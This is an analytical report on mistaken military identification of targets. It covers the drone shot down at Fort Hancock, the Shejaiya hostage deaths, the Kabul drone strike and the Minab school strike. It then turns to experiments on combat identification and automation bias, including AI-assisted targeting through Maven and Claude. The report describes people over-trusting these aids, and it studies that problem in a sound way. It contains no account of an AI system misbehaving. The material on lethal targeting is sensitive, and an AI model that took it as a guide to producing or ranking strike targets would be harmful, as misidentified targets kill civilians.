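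The Kuwaitis also had reason to be afraid. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays an account from one of the Journal's sources that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar picked up the American jets flying towards them. An Iranian drone had recently killed six US troops at a Kuwaiti port. Iranian jets were a danger too. That week, a Qatari fighter shot down two that were on their way to attack an air base.

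American commanders presumably knew where their own F-15Es were. The most important open question is whether anyone told the Kuwaiti pilot or the people directing him. If the former pilot's suggestion is right, a Kuwaiti controller gave the pilot a wrong identification, and the pilot might have trusted it more than his own eyes. Over Iraq in 1994, by contrast, the radar plane's crew gave the F-15 pilots no identification.

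### The border agency's drone

In February 2026, probably on the 25th, US soldiers at Fort Hancock, a small Texas town on the Mexican border, used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* and Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* give that date. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) gives the 26th, the day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed airspace in response.

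The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA admitted in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. They did not say whose drone it was or what weapon the soldiers had used, as Slayton (2026) pointed out in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*. Members of Congress, whom officials had notified, said the drone was CBP's, and congressional aides and an unnamed official said the weapon was a laser. Later press reports treat both claims as established.

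The reason for the mistake is less certain. CBS News' short item *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that CBP had not told the Pentagon its aircraft would be in the area, but it names no source. The agencies nearly conceded this when they promised "increased cooperation and communication". If the report is correct, the people who knew the drone was harmless worked for the same government as the unit that fired, on the same stretch of border and against the same smugglers.

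Two weeks earlier, CBP officers had themselves carelessly fired a laser, borrowed from the Pentagon, at what turned out to be a metallic balloon, according to Demirjian in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*. The FAA had not approved its use, and responded on 10 February by closing the airspace over El Paso for several hours. Federal law required the military to coordinate with the FAA before bringing in such weapons, but the agencies disagreed for months about whether that meant getting the FAA's permission. *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reported that three Democrats in the House of Representatives blamed the White House for sidestepping a bill on training and coordination.

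In April the FAA concluded that the lasers posed no increased risk to the flying public and signed an agreement with the Pentagon allowing their use along the border. By September, soldiers had shot down eleven drones with a laser in ten days, and officials described regular coordination with the FAA, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. But the FAA's assessment was about passenger aircraft, and a laser crew cannot learn from it where CBP is flying its drones that day. In the demonstration the reporters watched, the soldiers tracked the target on a camera feed, which might show the type of drone but often not its owner.

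The Pentagon counts more than 1,000 drone incursions along the border each month, so a crew there may reasonably think that an unknown drone is probably a smuggler's. That does not help much in identifying a particular drone, because friendly drones fly over the same ground. The soldiers would have learned far more by calling CBP, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they lacked the time.

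### Why permission arrives before information

A commander can give every unit permission to fire with a single order, issued in advance, that stays in force until someone changes it. But information about a particular aircraft has to be sent again for every flight, to whichever unit will encounter it. In Iraq in 2003, one order could cover every Patriot battery, but telling each battery about every coalition sortie would have taken more than two million notices. Units can therefore be given the authority to fire much faster than they can be given the information they need to use it well.

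The information often has further to travel as well, because it has to pass between organisations. The Black Hawks belonged to the Army and the fighters to the Air Force. Civil controllers cleared Flight 752, and the Revolutionary Guards shot it down. Of the other two cases, one involved two countries' air forces and the other involved two arms of the US government. Permission to fire comes down one chain of command, but the identification may be held in another and have to go up that chain, across and down again. If each hand-off works 95% of the time (an invented figure), a message that needs six will arrive about 74% of the time. Being in the same organisation does not solve the problem, though, since the Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own strike group.

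Delegation can also keep a unit from learning what others know about an aircraft. When a unit asks for permission to fire, it describes the track to someone who may recognise it. A unit with standing permission doesn't have to ask, so that person may never hear about the track. A rule that makes units report before they fire can therefore be useful even if headquarters almost never refuses.

Reporting is useful only if the person on the other end knows something the shooter doesn't. The crew of the Vincennes checked with a headquarters that had only the ship's own report to go on. By contrast, the officer who called off the F-15s a week before the Black Hawk shootdown had worked out for himself that the Iraqi aircraft was outside the no-fly zone. The person who knows must also think it is their job to speak. The F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had described their contacts to a radar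 plane's crew who could have identified them, but the crew told investigators that they did not consider themselves responsible for the Army's helicopters.

Commanders can share some information in advance, just as they can give permission to fire in advance. Within a day of the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule. This was easy to do, and had they done it earlier, the F-15 pilots would probably have thought of Black Hawks before Hinds. Schedules work less well for flights that nobody can plan, such as a damaged jet returning early or a drone following a smuggler. For those, units need shared tracks or agreed air corridors, and shooters need to check them before firing.

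## Do the same errors occur in strikes on people and buildings?

The same errors occur in strikes on people and buildings, often with less excuse. Air defence crews may have only minutes to decide, but someone planning a strike on a building can usually look again the next day. Ground and air forces also attack targets by class, and their descriptions of a class can be as faulty as those in air defence. They may define a class by place (anyone in this area), by behaviour (anyone who acts like this) or by list (anything already entered as a target).

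### By place: the hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka, in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. The men had escaped their captors. They came out of a building shirtless, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. A soldier tens of metres away felt threatened, called out that they were terrorists and opened fire. Two died at once, and the third fled wounded into a building.

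The Israeli army's own inquiry, published two weeks later, found that commanders had then ordered the troops to hold fire so that they could identify the third man. About a quarter of an hour after the first shots, he called for help in Hebrew and the battalion commander told him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order to hold fire over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

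The army had missed earlier chances to recognise the hostages. Five days before, soldiers heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building in the area and took them for a Hamas trick. The day before, a drone filmed signs asking for help for three hostages, but the army suspected a booby trap. Commanders knew hostages might be in Shejaiya and had held back strikes on some buildings for that reason, but the soldiers on the ground were not prepared for hostages to walk up to them.

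Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths, but that the soldiers had acted without malice and to the best of their understanding. The army also said that shooting at people with a white flag broke its rules of engagement. The soldiers seem to have assumed that everyone in Shejaiya was a target, but the inquiry did not find that anyone had declared this. The army had told civilians to leave the district, and Hamas fighters there wore ordinary clothes.

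Whether such assumptions amounted to a policy is disputed. In 2024 the newspaper Haaretz reported, based on interviews with officers and reservists, that commanders in Gaza set "kill zones" around their positions and that troops shot anyone who entered. The army denied defining such zones.

A rule that identifies targets by location makes contrary evidence very hard to use. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 100% certain stays 100% certain whatever the evidence. Soldiers who are sure that only enemies remain in an area will probably take a white cloth or a shout in Hebrew for a trick. The standing label for tracks from Iran had a similar effect on the crew of the Vincennes.

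The first soldier had very little time, though Halevi later told troops that two seconds were enough to notice bare chests and raised hands. The commanders used the quarter of an hour before the third death to try to correct the mistake, but their order did not reach everyone who could shoot.

### By behaviour: signature strikes and the Kabul drone strike

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identities the attacker does not know but whose conduct fits a pattern associated with enemy fighters. The pattern might be travelling armed in a convoy or training at a camp. The CIA began using such strikes on a large scale in Pakistan in 2008. Officials contrasted them with "personality strikes", which targeted a known person.

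The argument for signature strikes is that most fighters are not on anyone's list of names, and an armed group can replace a few leaders more easily than its trained men. The objection is that innocent people do many of the same things as fighters. In Pakistan's tribal areas, many men who had nothing to do with al-Qaeda carried rifles. Becker and Shane reported in The New York Times in 2012 that some State Department officials joked that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thought it had found a terrorist training camp.

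The same article reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. A false engagement therefore goes into the records as a success unless somebody investigates it, so the records cannot show whether the pattern reliably identified combatants.

Long surveillance does not prevent misidentification if the cameras cannot see who is inside a building. In January 2015, a US drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan–Pakistani border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. But captors keep hostages indoors, so the compound would probably have looked the same from above with or without them.

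In Kabul, analysts misread what they could clearly see. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, US forces followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a place that analysts connected with Islamic State, and he and others loaded containers that the analysts thought held explosives but that almost certainly held water. When he got home, a US drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

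Pentagon analysts identified Ahmadi as an attacker from what he did, without knowing who he was, though the Pentagon did not call this a signature strike. The commander of the unit running the strike had the authority to decide and could act in self-defence without the slower approval required for planned strikes.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors combined with "confirmation bias" and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He thought the warning about a Corolla had probably been right, but that US forces had followed the wrong one. White Corollas are very common in Kabul. Once the analysts had linked this car to the plot, they took each later stop as further evidence of the link.

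Watching someone for longer can make misidentification more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innocent driver has a 3% chance of doing something that looks suspicious in any 15-minute period. Over eight hours, the chance that he does so at least once is 1 − 0.97^32, or about 62%. Analysts who remember the suspicious moments and forget the ordinary ones will become more certain over the day that he is a target, even though he is innocent.

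Said also reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking. He found no breach of the law and called the strike an honest mistake. He recommended, among other things, adding a "red team" to the strike cell to argue against the prevailing view. A red team could have helped that day. The team on duty believed that a bomb was about to go off, but it had followed the car for most of a working day, so someone would have had time to list innocent explanations for what the driver was doing.

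### By list: the school at Minab

The attack on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was not carried out in such an emergency. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school during morning lessons. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of their base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up between the two sites, the watchtowers came down and the school got three public entrances.

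The sources disagree about how many people died:

- Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a range of 157 to 168. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, has names for 157 of the dead, including 123 children.
- Just Security puts the number at no fewer than 165.
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
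- Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July.

In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the early figures because they all came from the Iranian government. Airwars' list of names largely resolves that doubt. It also suggests that state media's count of children is too high, since Airwars counts at least 34 adults among at most 168 dead. Perhaps someone mistook the total number of dead for the number of children.

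#### How the school stayed on the list

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the causes. It is a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It and the other reporting describe a mistake that several people passed along.

The mistake started in the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used that outdated data to set the coordinates. According to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but nobody may look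 at the entry again until planners consider a strike.

In 2019 at least one analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main database that planners use for targeting. The US military therefore had a correct identification for about seven years that did not reach the people choosing targets, much as the radar plane's crew over Iraq in 1994 had information that the fighter pilots needed.

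Planners also had a warning that did not depend on the analyst, because their software carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises an earlier CNN report. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Such an alert shows only that a record is old. Commanders could therefore have ignored it without anyone knowing that the building was a school, although the alert was meant to prompt a check.

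The later reviews did not catch the mistake because they relied on the same record. Just Security points out that a military lawyer working from the DIA's classification would not have found it. The Pentagon's civilian harm specialists, who might have mapped the surroundings independently, never reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90% across several teams, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The officials told Bloomberg that the specialists did not have to review the site, and that it was unclear whether they would have raised questions about the school.

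The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such an error still listed the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike.

#### There was time to check

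Nobody at Central Command was in danger from a fixed building in Minab, and the United States had chosen the date of the attack. The planners had a military reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But that was a reason to strike the most dangerous targets first, and it doesn't explain why a building with an outdated record had to be among them.

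Checking the targets would also have taken a manageable amount of time. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare one target with recent satellite images (an invented figure), 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The list of possible targets ran into the thousands, and some sites would need much more work. The school probably would not have, because an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, and the school had been online for years.

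There may have been time to reconsider during the attack, but accounts conflict. Officials cited by Bloomberg describe two missiles, while Just Security reports three hits in rapid succession. A photo caption carried by Fox News mentions two air strikes about 40 minutes apart. Just Security also reports that after the first hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone assessed the first hit before the next missile arrived.

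#### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, software made by the American data company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose targets and coordinate attacks. Reader Supported News reports that planners can use it to generate target lists from the database with help from AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude, and to rank the targets by measures such as distance or probability of destruction.

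According to Bloomberg, the school was entered into Maven with its old military classification and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, but much of the work took minutes in this case. No public evidence shows that the software classified the building as military. People had done that years earlier, so the Minab case is weak evidence of how accurately an automated classifier can identify a building.

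The dispute is over whether people trusted the software to do a job it did not do. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It was not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because staff were relying on Maven to warn them and it did not. This would explain why a person skipped the check even if Maven worked as designed.

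This account seems to conflict with CNN's, in which the software warned about old data and commanders went ahead anyway. Both could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if commanders dismissed them and staff later in the process never saw them. Better alerts would help staff who expect a warning and get none, but they would not help if commanders ignore the warnings. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

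Before these later reports, Just Security noted that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to be the source of the error, but it raised the possibility that such a tool had given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". That seems the most plausible role for Maven on the present evidence, though all of that evidence comes from unnamed sources and from a company defending its product.

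#### The unpublished findings

The US government has not published its findings or publicly accepted responsibility. Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it". An investigating general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to Cohen, and the command has kept it since. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said the general's investigation was meant to replace it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the report's release until after the congressional elections, although nobody had made a final decision on timing.

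United Nations investigators published a finding in September that the United States had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

### Who may approve a strike

A policy that President Biden adopted in 2022 generally required the president's approval for strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones. CBS News reported in February 2025 that President Trump had lifted these limits and that Hegseth had signed a directive that let commanders authorise air strikes and raids themselves and widened the range of people they could target. The directive probably had little to do with the Minab strike, which was part of a planned war against another state.

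Delegated authority lets commanders strike faster, which matters because a suspect may be in the open for only an hour, but an official outside the command no longer has to hear the evidence before each strike. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives an official civilian death toll for the first year under the new rules. That toll can't show the effect of the rules, because the United States also fought a large bombing campaign in Yemen that year.

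That count leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific that the administration accuses of smuggling drugs. The authority to fire moved up the chain of command in that campaign. US Southern Command, which carries out the strikes, has announced some of them as made "at the direction of" Hegseth, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The campaign has killed as many as 250 people.

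Even with approval from the top, identification was not reliable enough for Southern Command's own purposes. The command paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake and partly to evaluate its procedures. When it resumed them in August, it had new guidance to "enhance positive identification" of vessels, but it would not tell The Daily Beast what it had changed. If Hegseth relies on the command's cameras and reports, his approval adds no evidence about who is aboard, just as headquarters could add none for the Vincennes.

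## How well do people identify targets under pressure, alone and with an automated aid?

Investigators start from a shootdown or a mistaken strike, so they learn little about how often people in the same position identify targets correctly. Experimenters can count correct decisions too, because they know what every target is, and they can change one condition at a time. But many of their participants are students, nobody shoots back, and enemies may be as common as friends, whereas most aircraft that approach a warship are harmless. The error rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to combat, though the differences between conditions are more useful.

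In signal detection theory, someone who starts firing on more friends has become either worse at telling friends from enemies (lower sensitivity) or more inclined to fire (a lower criterion). Better sensors and recognition drills raise sensitivity. They do little for a soldier who can see the difference but is more inclined to fire because of a briefing, expectations or tiredness.

### People without an aid

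Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, tested what happens when friends and enemies do not look as expected. Participants played an infantry soldier in a computer game and had to shoot only the enemies among the human figures that came into view. Enemies differed from friends in uniform, equipment and behaviour. In some rounds the experimenters made one of these cues unreliable.

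Participants stayed equally good at telling friends from enemies, but their readiness to fire changed. They became slightly more willing to shoot when some enemies had an unexpected feature, and much less willing when some friends did. The uncertain cues changed how many enemies they hit but had no measurable effect on how many friends they shot. So if soldiers hit fewer enemies after an ally in unfamiliar uniforms joins them, their commander may blame poor recognition when the real problem is reluctance to fire.

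How ready people are to fire in such a game also depends on the briefing. In pilot studies for a later experiment, participants worried so much about shooting friends that the experimenters thought they were too cautious. The experimenters then told the next participants that the enemy was about to attack an orphanage.

Being told to expect an enemy can strongly affect whether people shoot. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put about 300 American police officers through a simulated call in which a man suddenly produced a mobile phone. About 62% of the officers shot him when the dispatcher had said that he seemed to be holding a gun, compared with 28% when there was no such update and 6% when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone. The test was more realistic than most because working officers faced a life-sized video. But because the man never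 had a gun, the experiment cannot show how many officers the same warning would have saved from an armed man, or separate sensitivity from the criterion, which requires both armed and unarmed targets.

Training people to ignore such warnings would be wrong, because a dispatcher's report is real evidence. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argue instead for training soldiers to overcome mistaken expectations under anxiety and during long operations. Their paper is a research agenda, so it gives reasons to try this training but does not measure its effect.

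Tired people may also fire on a target that they could have recognised. Psychologists study this with a task in which people must press a button for 89% of signals and hold back for the other 11%. People get into a rhythm of pressing and fail to stop, and those who press fastest fail most often. Drummond, Paulus and Tapert (2006) kept healthy adults awake for two nights and gave them a similar task. After one night, the participants began pressing when they should have held back, but they did not start missing signals to press until later.

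The task resembles the middle of a raid, when nearly every track is hostile and then a friendly aircraft appears, although pressing a button is very different from launching a missile. Practice at holding back a response may help. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) gave some people exercises in this and others exercises in visual search, then had them play a shooting game. The people who had practised holding back shot fewer civilians.

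### Ship crews and the TADMUS programme

A warship's captain rarely identifies a target alone. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s. Psychologists gave naval officers simulated air defence problems with many ambiguous aircraft, then designed displays and training to address the mistakes they saw.

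The experimental display plotted a track's speed and altitude over time, so an officer could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat. The altitude plot closely resembled the trend display that Crowe recommended after the Vincennes shootdown.

Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins (1996) tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers, who used their normal system either alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams spent less time talking to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Earlier identification suggests that they understood the situation better. But officers would also take more defensive action if the display merely made them more suspicious, so it matters how often they threatened or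 fired on harmless aircraft. Less talk could also be a bad sign if nobody was asking questions.

One training method, which Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman developed with colleagues, required officers to suppose that their assessment was wrong and explain how the same evidence could have arisen. After the training, they noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations. This skill would have helped the Vincennes's officers ask why an aircraft they took for an attacking fighter was flying like an airliner bound for Dubai.

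In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained teams to change how they communicated when their workload increased, so that members passed on information others needed before being asked. These teams performed better than they had before training and better than an untrained comparison group.

The TADMUS experiments resemble a ship's operations room more closely than a game with one rifleman does, because the participants were officers doing their own jobs in teams. But the samples were small, and a simulator cannot reproduce months at sea. The programme also did not solve the problem for the Navy, since the investigators of the Gettysburg's 2024 shootdown found that the crew had failed to challenge their captain.

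### A light on the rifle and a map in the hand

Electronic aids for individual soldiers allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can turn them on or off, or make their information out of date. In Bryant and Smith (2011), *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, 24 participants played the same kind of shooting game, one round with no aid and one with each of two aids. One aid was a rifle-mounted IFF light that turned blue when the shooter interrogated a friend and otherwise stayed dark. The other was a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. The participants were employees and students of a Canadian defence laboratory and people from local universities.

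Both aids raised the share of enemies hit by roughly 10 percentage points and cut the share of friends shot by roughly 8 points, as estimated from the published test statistics. Both also raised sensitivity, and the two aids did not differ reliably on any of these measures.

The game had no civilians and the friends' transponders never failed, so the light stayed dark only for enemies. In the field, as with aircraft, a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy. Bryant and Smith acknowledge this, but their experiment could not measure how people handle an ambiguous signal.

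In a second experiment, the map showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier, a much shorter delay than the several minutes typical of real tracking systems at the time. False engagements rose by roughly 18 percentage points, and telling participants about the delay made no measurable difference. A friend who had moved could appear in the rifle sight where the map showed nobody. To correct for this, participants had to estimate each friend's current position while the figure in the sight might be an enemy. False engagements fell again when the map went back to showing current positions, so fatigue does not explain the rise. The experiment may understate the warning's effect, because every participant first used the delayed map without a warning and could have formed habits.

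Bryant and Smith conclude that the delay made participants readier to fire without making them worse at telling friends from enemies. The evidence for the second part is weak. Sensitivity is calculated as:

d′ = z(share of enemies hit) − z(share of friends shot)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. Take someone who hits 95% of enemies and shoots 5% of friends, which gives a sensitivity of 3.3. If the share of friends shot rises to 23% and the hits stay the same, sensitivity falls to 2.4. It would stay at 3.3 only if hits rose to 99.5%, and an experiment that used the data of 23 people can easily miss a change of that size. The published statistics are compatible with an average fall of up to about 0.7. An old map contains less information about where friends are now, so some loss of sensitivity seems likely. If so, no warning could have fully repaired it, and the remedy is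 faster updates.

Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested an aid on the M16A2 rifle and found no practical increase in reaction time from checking it. Neither the aid's reliability nor the degree of visibility significantly changed how many threats the shooters missed.

### What people make of "unknown"

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied the ambiguous answer, "unknown", that Bryant and Smith's first experiment left out. Their simulated rifle aid recognised friends by a helmet transponder that could fail, so an "unknown" could be an enemy or a friend. In an experiment published in 2009, they told some participants how reliable the aid was and left others to find out for themselves. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately after an "unknown". People misjudged the answer mainly when they had not been told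 how reliable the aid was, so the common summary that users misread "unknown" is too broad.

Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell users how often an "unknown" response means an enemy, because that depends on the share of targets that are enemies. Suppose an aid responds "unknown" when it receives no friendly reply. Enemies never produce one, and 20% of friends fail to. If half the targets are enemies, an "unknown" is an enemy 83% of the time. If 5% are enemies, it is an enemy 21% of the time. A manufacturer therefore cannot supply one figure that is correct for both settings.

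Aids can also give unintended hints about a target's identity. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers look for human targets in a virtual environment. The software highlighted possible targets without labelling them friend or enemy, but when it was better at detecting one side than the other, a highlight was a clue to which side the target was on. The highlighting helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night. They also adjusted how readily they called a highlighted figure an enemy, in the right direction but by less than the odds justified.

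### Too much trust and too little

The usual worry about such aids is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An Army general wanted Hawley's team to explain the same problem in Patriot crews, which he called "unwarranted trust in automation." The experiments support the worry in some conditions and contradict it in others.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians with little information. After they chose, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice in most cases, including on whether to kill. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and participants trusted the most human-looking version only slightly more than the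 least human-looking one.

Suppose that someone is right 70% of the time and receives advice that contains no information about the correct answer. If the advice disagrees with half of their decisions and they give way in two thirds of those disagreements, their accuracy drops to about 57%, so they would do better to ignore it.

Participants who were unsure, and who supposed that the machine could detect more than they could, may have had good reason to defer to it. A real targeting aid would presumably be more accurate than a coin toss, so the experiment is strongest as evidence that people will defer to an adviser whose reliability has not been shown. It also weakens the case for a popular safeguard, having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because Holbrook's participants did so and changed their minds anyway.

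Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested a much larger group, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, on identifying aircraft with or without advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to taking its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected how much they relied on the advice. These were members of the public answering a survey, so the pattern may not hold for a crew that has trained on one system for years.

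*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI. That explanation is reasonable, but people at a selective academy differ from the public in other ways, and nobody assigned them to military training at random. The paper also claims the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This claim holds only under a fairly narrow definition, because researchers had already measured how soldiers respond to imperfect aids.

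The paper adds that some of the danger comes from decisions made high up in a military organisation, which an experiment on individuals cannot detect. Hawley thought this was also true in the case of the Patriot crews.

#### People who stop using the aid

The evidence against a general automation bias comes largely from people who have seen a machine fail. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students expected the aid to perform well, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was more reliable than they were. Explaining why the aid might err restored some of their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

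Researchers use the term "disuse" for neglecting an automated aid. It is dangerous in air defence because a crew that ignores an accurate warning may miss a real attack. The Stark's console operator did something similar when he switched off an alarm that sounded too often.

One unreliable machine can also lead people to distrust the whole system, which PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* calls a "pull-down effect". In that research, experienced fighter pilots could still tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that expertise limits the effect.

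People's reports of their own trust are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants took advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a human. Many doubted the robot's moral understanding, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. This does not necessarily contradict Holbrook's result, because people who defer to a machine may sincerely believe they are using their own judgement.

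In a 2026 study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, aviators' answers to questions about trust also did not predict how they used automation. The busier they were, the more they complied with it. They were also more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking. If missile crews respond the same way, they will check the automation least during a raid, when a false label can do the most harm.

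*Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that much of the research on trust concerns older kinds of automated systems, and notably less of it concerns AI. This limits how far the results of the 2001 and 2003 student experiments, in which the aid gave answers without explanations, can be applied to AI. People might trust a system more if it explains its answers fluently, whether or not the explanations are sound.

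### When a person improves on the machine

A person with an aid should do better than the aid alone if the person overrules it mostly when it is wrong. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) had 91 students view 226 slides of terrain, some with camouflaged soldiers. Each student had either no aid or one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse (going along with the aid's wrong answer) was 27%, compared with 13% for disuse (rejecting a right one), and misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

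A good aid is right far more often than it is wrong, so people can make more mistakes by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones, even if they seldom reject right answers. The higher error rate when the aid is wrong is therefore not enough reason for more scepticism. The table illustrates this by assuming that the average error rates, 27% when the aid is wrong and 13% when it is right, apply to all three aids. It does not show the actual results for each group.

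| How often the aid is right | Errors by the aid alone | Errors by the person with the aid | Share of overrulings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% | 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 19% | 79% |

The students would have greatly improved the results of a poor aid but worsened those of the best one. The break-even point is an aid accuracy of about 85%. This calculation treats a missed soldier and a false sighting as equally bad, but a commander often would not. If false engagements are much worse than misses, letting the person veto a shot but not order one could be worthwhile even with an aid that is usually right.

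A bare answer leaves the person only two options, to accept it or overrule it. If the machine also shows how strong its evidence is, the person can combine that evidence with their own. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) finds, as its title indicates, that people tend to give the two roughly equal weight. Suppose that the person's sensitivity is d₁ and the machine's is d₂, that both measure evidence on the same standardised scale, and that their errors are independent. The sensitivity of the average is then:

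d′ = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √2

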